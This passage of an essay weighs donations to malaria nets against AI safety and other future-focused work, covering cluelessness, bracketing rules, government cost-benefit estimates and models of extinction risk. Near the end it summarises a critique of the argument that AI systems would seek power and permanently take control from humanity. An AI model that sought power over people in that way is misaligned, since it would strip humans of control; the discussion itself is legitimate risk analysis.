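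| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria donation | 10, 0, −100 | 10, 0, 50 |
| Wish donation | 0, 1, −100 | 0, 1, 50 |

After a wish donation, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, so the donation is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. After a malaria donation, the chance *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The donation is worth 60 − 150*p*, which ranges from 15 down to −60. The malaria donation is better only if *p* is below 0.36. Since *p* could be above or below that, neither donation is better across the whole range, and the maximality rule permits both.

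Finding a better malaria charity would hardly help, because the direct benefit would have to rise from 10 to more than 76 for the malaria donation to be the better choice at every probability in the range.

These numbers make the future outweigh everything else, but not everyone agrees that real charities are like this. One commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online discussion of his paper, said that uncertainty depends almost entirely on the facts of each case, and that it is smaller for the Against Malaria Foundation than Mogensen suggests. The commenter also asked why doubts about bed nets should apply to AI research or clean air. This is a fair challenge, because the argument for cluelessness has to be made separately for each project. But the example requires only a small effect on a very large future, which is hard to rule out for anything that changes who lives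 and who dies.

### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Most people will still feel that the donor should buy the nets. She knows that they help one child a great deal and that the wish helps another child a little, and she has no idea which donation is better for the future. Bracketing is a decision rule under which one sets aside the effects one is clueless about and chooses based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues set out two versions.

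Both depend on what it means for one option to be better for a group of beneficiaries, *J*. For each probability function *P* in the donor's set, let *V*(*a*, *J*, *P*) be the expected value of option *a*, counting only what happens to the members of *J*. Then:

*a* ≺ᴶ *b* if *V*(*a*, *J*, *P*) ≤ *V*(*b*, *J*, *P*) for every *P*, and *V*(*a*, *J*, *P*) < *V*(*b*, *J*, *P*) for at least one

Option *b* is better for the group than *a* if its value is higher under at least one probability function and lower under none. The options are equally good for the group if they have the same value under every function. If *a* has the higher value under some functions and *b* under others, the donor is clueless about that group.

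**Bottom-up bracketing** considers beneficiaries one at a time. The donor removes everyone for whom she is clueless, then adds up the effects on those who remain:

*B* = {*i* : the donor is not clueless about *i*}, and *b* ranks above *a* if *a* ≺ᴮ *b*

**Top-down bracketing** considers groups. The donor finds every group about which she is not clueless and keeps the maximal ones, meaning those that aren't part of a larger group of the same kind. Then *b* ranks above *a* if it is at least as good for every maximal group and better for at least one:

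*a* ≼ᴶ *b* for every maximal *J*, and *a* ≺ᴶ *b* for at least one

In the donation case, both versions are supposed to leave only the two children to consider, so that the malaria donation wins by 10 to 1. The published numbers don't quite give this result. The risk of depletion is 0.3 after a wish donation and at least 0.3 after a malaria donation. By the paper's definition, the wish donation is therefore better for the future, so the donor isn't clueless about the future and neither version ranks the two donations. If the range for the malaria donation started at 0.29 instead, both versions would recommend that donation. The example is easy to repair, but it is uncomfortable that the advice can depend on one percentage point at the edge of a range that nobody knows how to draw precisely.

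### From bracketing to neartermism

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing supports neartermism. If our probabilities about the far future should be very imprecise, we can't say which actions improve it, so we can't use strong longtermism to choose between them. Under bracketing, we choose by the effects we can compare. Those are mostly near-term, so the donor should act much as a neartermist would, even if she cares as much about people in the year 3000 as about anyone alive today.

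Greaves and MacAskill thought that no reasonable set of probabilities would include their pessimistic case for AI safety work, in which $100 saves only 0.001 lives. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that we know extinction would be bad. But that doesn't tell us whether a particular project makes it less likely. They borrow examples from Simon Friederich of efforts that could backfire:

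- Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.
- Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone to build a biological weapon.
- Warnings about catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

Training AI on human feedback may be an example from AI safety.

These examples show that such work could do harm, but not that we are clueless about all of it. A programme to detect large asteroids could conceivably backfire too, but few people would say they have no idea whether it made extinction less likely. So someone who accepts bracketing still has to examine future-focused projects one by one.

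Accepting neartermism also doesn't settle the choice between bed nets and AI safety. Bracketing sets effects aside because nobody can estimate them, not because they are far off, and a catastrophe could happen soon. If AI kills everyone in 2029, it will kill the children sleeping under this year's nets, so a donor who expects that has a reason to fund AI safety even after setting aside all future generations.

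Her choice then depends on whether she can tell that her work makes the catastrophe less likely. If she can, she should count the benefit to everyone alive today, including the children under the nets. If she thinks her work might just as easily speed up dangerous AI, she is clueless about its effect on almost everyone, and under bracketing she should choose nets instead. Friederich's examples are as relevant to a catastrophe in 2029 as to one in 2129, though the earlier one requires predicting a shorter chain of events.

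### Where bracketing goes wrong

Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The next table uses the paper's numbers for three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cara.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

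Option B produces 20 units of good however the coin lands, and option A produces 11. But Ben does better under A if the coin always lands heads and better under B if it always lands tails, so we are clueless about him. The same is true of Cara, with heads and tails swapped. Bottom-up bracketing removes them both, leaving only Ann, who slightly prefers A, so it recommends A. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that we should choose an option that is better in every state of the world. Top-down bracketing avoids the mistake because we aren't clueless about the three people as a group. Kollin and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

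Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Here only Ann and Ben are affected:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Option B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Option C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Whether A or B is better for Ben depends on the coin toss, so we compare them by Ann's interests alone, and A ranks higher. For the same reason, B ranks above C. But C is better than A for Ben however the coin lands, and he gains more than Ann loses, so C ranks above A.

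A circle like this could lead someone to lose money or anything else she values. Suppose she has A and knows that she will soon be offered B and then, if she refuses it, C. She can work out that she would end up with B. If someone now offers her a slightly worse version of A that ends the trading, she will take it, because she still ranks it above B. She will then have something worse than A, though she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

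Kollin and colleagues reply that she should compare whole plans. She first discards any plan that would have her choose something worse for everyone taken together, whichever probabilities she uses, and then brackets among the remaining plans. In this case she refuses the worse version of A and later accepts B. They aren't confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices. The method may fail to recommend gathering information that would change which effects she can bracket, which is a serious gap for a donor deciding whether to pay for research.

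The most serious practical objection is that the answer depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. Suppose a malaria donation is sure to help people in the 22nd century and sure to harm people in the 23rd, with each effect between 1 and 50 units. If "the future" is one beneficiary, the donor is clueless about it, sets it aside and buys nets. If each century is a separate beneficiary, she isn't clueless about either, and bottom-up bracketing has to count both. The total could then favour either nets or wishes, so bottom-up bracketing gives no answer. Top-down bracketing gives none either, because nets are better for one maximal group and wishes are better for another.

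Individual people seem the natural units, but our actions affect who will exist, so it is hard to say what would be better for a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest regions of space and time may work better. But a region can't be happy or suffer, so it is odd for a moral conclusion to depend on where we draw its boundaries.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far the donor at least knows what she is uncertain about. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the authors of the bracketing paper, thinks the greater difficulty is unawareness. Some consequences never occur to us, and we imagine others only in vague terms, such as "misaligned AI takes over". DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a post that summarises his case, sets out the argument in three premises:

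1. To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must in some sense expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no good argument that this ideal self would rate the action higher, lower or the same.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions, across the whole universe and for all time, is that coarse.

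It follows that we have no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. This conclusion is much broader than Mogensen's, because it applies to the choice between funding bed nets and burning the money as well as the choice between funding nets and granting wishes. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people also have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on adding up every consequence.

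He supports the third premise by pointing out that people trying to improve the world on a large scale keep discovering considerations that make a seemingly good plan look bad, or the reverse. We also don't come across ideas at random, and may notice the interesting ones first. The longest tests of how well people forecast effects cover a couple of decades and ordinary programmes such as deworming, so they give little reason to trust forecasts of what happens after superintelligent AI arrives.

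DiGiovanni credits Ngo with the objection that unawareness affects everyday decisions too, and nobody thinks we are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. He thinks we are clueless once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that decisions about the whole future are well past that point. Others object that some actions are obviously better than others, so one of the argument's premises must be false. DiGiovanni replies that we can't see which action has better total consequences in the way we can see that a cup is on a table. He has a point, but the objectors don't need to see it directly if they are more confident that buying nets beats burning the money than that all three premises are true, and many people will be.

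### Using one number anyway

In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited essays against DiGiovanni's argument. A reader called Arepo replied in the comments that there was no problem to solve, because precise expected values work well for short-term decisions and long-term ones are no different in principle. Another reader, commenting on DiGiovanni's post, was also unconcerned and cited Adam Elga's paper "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp". Greaves herself says this response may turn out to be right.

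DiGiovanni answers that choosing one precise probability over many others without a reason is arbitrary. Arepo thought that all beliefs ultimately rest on something arbitrary, and that we don't give up our other beliefs because of it.

In the donation example, a donor who uses a single probability always gets an answer, but it may not be the one she expects. If she takes the middle of the range, 0.55, the malaria donation is worth −22.5 and she should pay for the wish. If she takes 0.32, it is worth 12 and she should buy nets. Two sensible people could read the same evidence, choose these two numbers and have no further arguments to offer each other. Precise probabilities therefore let her avoid cluelessness but don't support nets in particular. Future effects also still determine the result, so precise probabilities are more useful to longtermists than to neartermists.

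A different reply is that if we don't know whether the consequences we haven't thought of are good or bad, perhaps we should expect them to cancel out. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this view to MacAskill and Soares. In the donation example, it would mean using 0.3 for both donations, and nets would come out ahead by 15 to 6. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which way the effects point is no reason to think they balance exactly. He adds that discovering a new consequence should also change our view of the ones we still haven't discovered, and we would then no longer expect them to balance. Arepo agreed that people should update when they learn something, but was happy to count "genuine unknowns" as zero until then.

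They seem partly to be discussing different effects. Counting an effect as zero is reasonable when we have no information about it, as with the old woman and the dictator. It is much less reasonable for population growth, where we have a lot of information but can't tell what the overall effect is. A donor can't claim to know nothing about an effect just because the arguments about it are hard to weigh.

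### What the 2026 competition produced

The competition received 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the judges awarded a first prize of $2,500 and two second prizes of $1,500, but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an entry that significantly changed the debate. The judges said that their minds hadn't changed much. They were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the bracketing paper. All three had already published in defence of cluelessness or of a response to it, which made them well qualified to spot a bad objection but also unusually hard to persuade.

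The winner, Elliott Thornley, attacked the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose that a donor's set contains only two probability functions, and that three projects have these expected values (the numbers are invented):

| | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project A | 10 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 |
| Project C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

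Neither A nor B beats C on both functions, so the maximality rule permits C if these three are the only options. But tossing a coin between A and B beats C on both, so the donor has an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss to C. If real choices are sometimes like this, we sometimes have a justified preference. Thornley proposed that donors rule out projects like C and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one function.

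Clifton thought this was a neat argument, but it didn't persuade him, because a project can be best under one probability function and terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might look best on one view of the future, while on another the employee should leave and campaign for a pause. He also doubted that people can tell in practice which of their options are like C. Even if Thornley is right, his rule gives a donor little help in choosing between nets and AI research, because each is probably best according to somebody's reasonable probabilities.

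Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that the maximality rule is too sensitive to outliers. If 99 probability functions favour nets and one favours wishes, the rule treats the donor as if she had no idea. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas takes the middle of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference by the sum of half the width of each range:

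degree of preference = (midpoint of *a* − midpoint of *b*) ÷ (half-width of *a* + half-width of *b*)

For the malaria and wish donations, the formula gives (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, a fairly strong preference for the wish. If the risk of depletion after a malaria donation ran from 0.2 to 0.5, the result would be +0.07, a very slight preference for nets. So the formula, like bracketing, depends heavily on the ends of the range, which Clifton thinks are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice.

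The other second prize went to an essay by someone writing as Impartial Partially, who defended bottom-up bracketing. On this view, altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the example with the biased coin, Ann has a complaint if we choose option B, but we can't say that either Ben or Cara has one if we choose option A. Impartial Partially asks why a total that nobody experiences should override Ann's complaint. The essay moved DiGiovanni somewhat towards the bottom-up version. But he doubts that it will guide anyone's choices, because a malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we are clueless about the balance.

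DiGiovanni thinks the work a person should do depends on where she rejects his argument. Someone who thinks bracketing can justify an impartial choice should probably favour neartermist causes. Someone who trusts her best guess about all the consequences should look for the work that seems best when even the strange ones are counted. That might be preventing extinction, but the case for it needs to be more careful than the one people usually give. Someone who thinks we can justify only cautious steps might save her money until we know more.

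A donor could also give up on total consequences and follow some other moral view. One of the judges pointed out that this is harder than it sounds, because on any plausible view we should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. A donor who accepts that still has to explain why the long-run effects of saving them don't make us clueless again.

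## How much depends on the far future

A donor who gives no weight to distant generations can still count the people alive today whom an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic would kill. Whether protecting them is enough to justify future-focused work depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a given donation would lower the risk.

### Counting only people alive now

Suppose a donor has $10 million. If malaria nets save a life for every $5,000 spent, her money would save 2,000 people. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion, so spending the money on research instead would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by 2,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 4 million, to save as many people in expectation.

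GiveWell's current estimates range from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for nets. At $3,500, the $10 million saves about 2,860 people, and the research has to cut the risk by 1 in 2.8 million to match that. At $5,500, it saves about 1,820, and the research has to cut the risk by 1 in 4.4 million.

Nobody could tell whether the research had achieved such a small cut. If the risk started at 5%, it would fall to 4.999975%, while well-informed people disagree about the starting figure by several percentage points. We can also observe only one world, which will almost certainly turn out the same with or without the research. The donor has to calculate the cut from guesses about two larger numbers, the likelihood of the catastrophe and the share of that risk that $1 billion of work would remove. If every dollar does equal good, $10 million removes a hundredth as much.

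| Chance of catastrophe | Share removed by $1 billion | Risk cut by $10 million | Present lives saved, in expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 20 million | 400 |

The second row uses the figures with which Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism. On those figures, AI safety work saves fewer than half as many present people as nets, so their case depends on counting later generations. But 0.1% was their cautious minimum. With the 5% from the survey they cited, the same work saves 20 times as many present people as nets. The third row keeps the 5% but assumes that money achieves less, and nets again save more people.

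Two adjustments make the target harder to reach. Nets mostly save young children, who might have 60 years ahead of them, while the average person alive today has perhaps 40. If the donor counts years of life instead of lives, the research has to cut the risk by 1 in 2.7 million. The second adjustment, for when the catastrophe would happen, matters more. Most people alive today will be dead by 2090, so preventing a catastrophe in that year does little for them, and an estimate of the risk over a whole century overstates what they stand to gain. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years hardly needs to make this second adjustment.

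### What a government would pay to protect its own citizens

Governments regularly put a price on small risks of death. They estimate how much people will pay to avoid such risks, for example from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and scale this up to a whole life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the "value of a statistical life" is $10 million.

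Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

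They then propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. Their calculation has four steps:

1. The package lowers the risk of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
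2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit arrives at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package is therefore worth its cost to a government that ignores foreigners and everyone not yet born. Its cost would exceed its benefits to Americans if it cut the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. With that figure, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits to Americans are more than 20 times the cost.

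The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. It rests on a thought experiment in which readers imagine many versions of the coming decade, all consistent with what we know, and are asked to agree that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one in a thousand. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The pandemic measures have better support, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

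However, it is much easier to pass a government's test than to save lives as cheaply as bed nets do. Reducing the chance that 5 billion people die by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each. Bed nets save a life for about a fifteenth of that. Even if the package reduced the chance by 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000, about three times as much as with nets. The US government can reasonably fund the package because its alternatives are other ways of protecting Americans, but a donor who counts everyone equally has cheaper ways to save lives.

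Parts of the package might still save more lives per dollar than nets. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At $5,000 a life, the same money would save 2 million people through nets, if enough places still needed them. The AI work would match that if it cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points. This is less than half the reduction they assume for the whole package, but the AI work would have to achieve it with a fortieth of the money.

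The economist Charles Jones found an even stronger case for government spending. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of national income in the face of a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what they should give up if AI is at least as dangerous. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, and the best division satisfies:

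safety spending ÷ consumption = (% fall in risk from 1% more spending) × (risk of extinction) × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

For a rough lower bound, he takes 0.01 for the first term and 1% for the second. The third is about 180, because American policymakers value a life at around $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%.

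In the baseline case of his full model, the 1% risk arrives after ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year, even though this lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

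| Assumption | Best spending, % of national income a year |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| A year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| Future people count too, as one extra generation the size of the present one | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Without counting future generations, the best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of income. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small and hard to reduce, so even the first dollar spent on safety did less good than consuming it would have. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at the baseline, people should spend nothing. Counting one extra generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of runs where the best amount was zero to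 15%.

The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has evidence about what a year's national income would do for AI safety, since nobody has spent anything close to it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His results are good evidence that a country that takes a 1% risk of extinction seriously should spend a lot more on reducing it. Like Shulman and Thornley's results, they don't show that a dollar spent on safety research saves more lives than a dollar spent on nets.

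### If the danger never passes

Counting later generations usually makes the research look far better. How much better depends on how long humanity would survive after escaping this century's dangers. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that people who think the risk of extinction is very high have less reason than they suppose to expect an enormous benefit.

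He begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

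Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*. The benefit is therefore:

*fr* × *v* ÷ *r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a 20% risk lowers the risk ten times as much as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long, so either is worth half a century of human life. Even removing the risk completely for a hundred years is worth only one century.

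If the donor measures reductions in risk in percentage points, each point is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, while lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5*v*.

A century of human life is still worth a great deal next to $10 million of nets. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive throughout each century, and that the nets save 2,000 children who each live another 60 years. The research then has to meet these targets:

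| Risk in every century | Centuries gained by surviving this one | Compared with counting only people alive now | Risk cut needed to match the nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 12 times as much at stake | 1 in 33 million |
| 1% | 100 | 250 times | 1 in 670 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 25,000 times | 1 in 67 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ future people, equals ten billion people in each of 10,000 centuries, which matches the bottom row. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If he is right and the risk continues at that level, the answer is near the top row, where later generations make the research about ten times more valuable rather than tens of thousands of times. A factor of ten could still decide a close comparison with nets.

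Thorstad then makes the model more generous. If each century is better than the last, because there are more people or they live better lives, the future is worth more at any level of risk. He lets the value of the *n*th century be *n* times *v*, then *n*² times *v*. In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, he adds *n*³, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

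| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| *n* | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| *n*² | 4.5*v* | about 50,000*v* |
| *n*³ | 60.5*v* | about 75 million*v* |

Growth helps, but much more for someone who thinks the risk is low. Lowering the risk in every century, perhaps by founding a very durable institution, doesn't change the result much either. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century forever is worth only about 0.56*v*.

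### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested how the danger could be high and the future still long. A civilisation invents technologies that could destroy it, goes through a dangerous period while it learns to control them, and is fairly safe afterwards if it survives. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops to a much lower level, *s*. A safe future is worth *v*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth:

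*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be very large. The figures below are for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
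| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low, the same work is worth 1,600 times as much as in the simple model. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, almost none of that value is left, because even if humanity survives this century, it will probably die out in one of the next 49. *High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do everything she can to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but she should probably enjoy the time she has if it lasts all year.

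Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety soon and doubts all of them:

- **People may become wiser.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will learn patience and unity. Thorstad asks how this would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A world government would answer for only 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, so it would have at most about 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk.
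- **People may become richer.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled a society that spends more on safety as it grows, because further consumption matters less to rich people and they have more to lose. But his model assumes that consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. It also assumes that societies spend sensibly. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that steers asteroids away from Earth could steer them towards it.
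- **People may settle other planets.** This would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 this century, out of a total of one in six. A colony on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence, and settling distant stars would take millennia.

Some people expect a well-designed AI system to end the time of perils by managing every other danger, in which case making AI safe might be the last hard step. *High risk, low reward* mentions this argument in a footnote but leaves it aside as too large for the paper. Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis is therefore weakest on the argument that probably matters most to donors who fund AI safety.

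They can also reply that they don't need to be confident about it. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the most favourable cell of the table and otherwise believes the simple model. That 1% adds 1.6*v* to the value of cutting the risk by a tenth, which is 16 times what the simple model gives. To refute this, a critic has to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, but Thorstad's objections show only that nobody has made a good case for it yet.

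### When later events cancel the benefit

Events other than extinction could also undo a donor's achievement. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how the more time passes, the more likely it is that something will have made an earlier success irrelevant.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add a total of 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years by a small amount, *p*. Tarsney deliberately makes *p* tiny. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for the thousand years, it could improve its chance of survival by one percentage point. He then sets *p* in proportion to the share of that labour that $1 million would fund, which makes *p* 2 in 100 trillion.

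After the thousand years, "exogenous nullifying events" begin to cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or another intelligent species might evolve, or arrive from elsewhere, and fill the gap that human extinction would have left. In both cases, the world ends up the same whether or not the research succeeded. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). For a civilisation that stays on Earth and produces value *w* each year, the research is worth:

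*p* × *w* × ∫ *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*, or roughly *p* × *w* ÷ *r*

The rate *r* works like a discount rate, although Tarsney doesn't think later lives matter less. He assumes that humanity keeps producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually. The research then matches public health when *r* is 0.000000012.

In a second model, people start to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of the time since settlement began, so the benefit also grows until the cancelling events outweigh this growth. The research can then tolerate a much higher rate of such events.

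| Assumptions | Research wins if *r* is below | One cancelling event every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
| Humanity settles other stars | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays in the Solar System, with less cautious inputs | 0.006 a year | 170 years |

The last row raises *p* to 1 in 10 billion and assumes that people will eventually produce 100 times as much value each year as they do now. A catastrophe risk of one in six per century is about 0.0018 a year. At that rate, the research does less good than the alternative in the first two rows and more in the third, so the result depends more on the inputs than on whether humanity leaves Earth.

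Tarsney's cautious *p* is also far too small to matter to people alive today. If only benefits to them count, $1 million of research has to lower the risk by about 1 in 40 million to match nets, which is more than a million times *p*. Research that did so would easily pass even the hardest of his tests, provided humanity was likely to survive the rest of the thousand years. So his thresholds matter mainly for work that can't be justified by the interests of people now living.

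### Very small chances of a very large future

Nobody knows *r*, and Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to choose a single value for it. Suppose a donor is nearly certain that *r* is 1 in 1,000. In the model with space settlement, research then does about 0.0003 times as much good as public health. But she allows a one in a billion chance that *r* is 1 in 100 million, in which case research does about 450 billion times as much good. On average, research then does about 450 times as much good as public health, and almost all of that comes from the possibility to which she gives a one in a billion chance.

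The kind of future we imagine can have the same effect. Tarsney's main estimate uses an average of 300 million people around each star. Nick Bostrom has estimated that computers using a star's entire energy output could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives. A one in a billion chance of that would increase the average value per star by a factor of more than 30 million.

Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if we simply maximise expected value, but that it may then depend on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Philosophers call the willingness to act on such chances, however small, "fanaticism". Longtermists can reply that ignoring small probabilities is also unattractive, since voting or wearing a seat belt only slightly raises the chance of a good outcome. This seems right for probabilities like 1 in 4 million, which are much better odds than most lottery tickets offer. It is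 less convincing when the probability is a guess of 1 in a billion, because nobody can tell such a guess from 1 in a trillion. Karnofsky's adjustment would sharply reduce such estimates.

The case for preventing extinction also depends on whether a large future would be good. The essayist Brian Tomasik, who thinks that reducing suffering should come first, worries that settling space could multiply suffering enormously. On this view, preventing extinction might do harm, and future-focused work should instead try to reduce the suffering in whatever future we get.

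Tomasik has also compared the value of reducing suffering soon with that of reducing it in the far future, and thinks the gap is smaller than it looks. His most unusual reason is that we might be living in one of many short computer simulations. In that case, people in every copy of our situation would make the same choice, so helping someone today would help many people at once, while most copies would have no far future to improve. If far-future work would otherwise be a million times better, and there is a 1% chance of 10,000 such copies, then help given today is worth about 100 times more on average, and far-future work is only about 10,000 times better. Tomasik's own rough calculation also leaves the far future ahead by several orders of magnitude. Critics of the case for the far future dislike its reliance on improbable scenarios with huge numbers, and Tomasik's argument relies on one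 too.

### How many decisions longtermism covers

Even if longtermism is right about some decisions, it may not be right about most of them. Strong longtermism depends on there being real projects that benefit the far future more than anything else benefits the present. *High risk, low reward* argues that if extinction risk is high and stays high, preventing extinction may often not meet this standard. Thorstad still thinks some work to prevent extinction could be very valuable, and that some of it may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive now.

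Thorstad has also questioned the project longtermists rely on most, preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, because power is useful for most goals. Thorstad agrees that power is useful but denies that this makes a catastrophe likely. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other things too. Someone who expects a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would value power so much, and people so little, that they would permanently take power from everyone.

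As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence about future systems, because it shows that a model can answer a moral question correctly, but not how a far more capable one would act if it had the chance to take control. His criticism of the general argument is stronger, though he notes that there are other arguments he hasn't examined.

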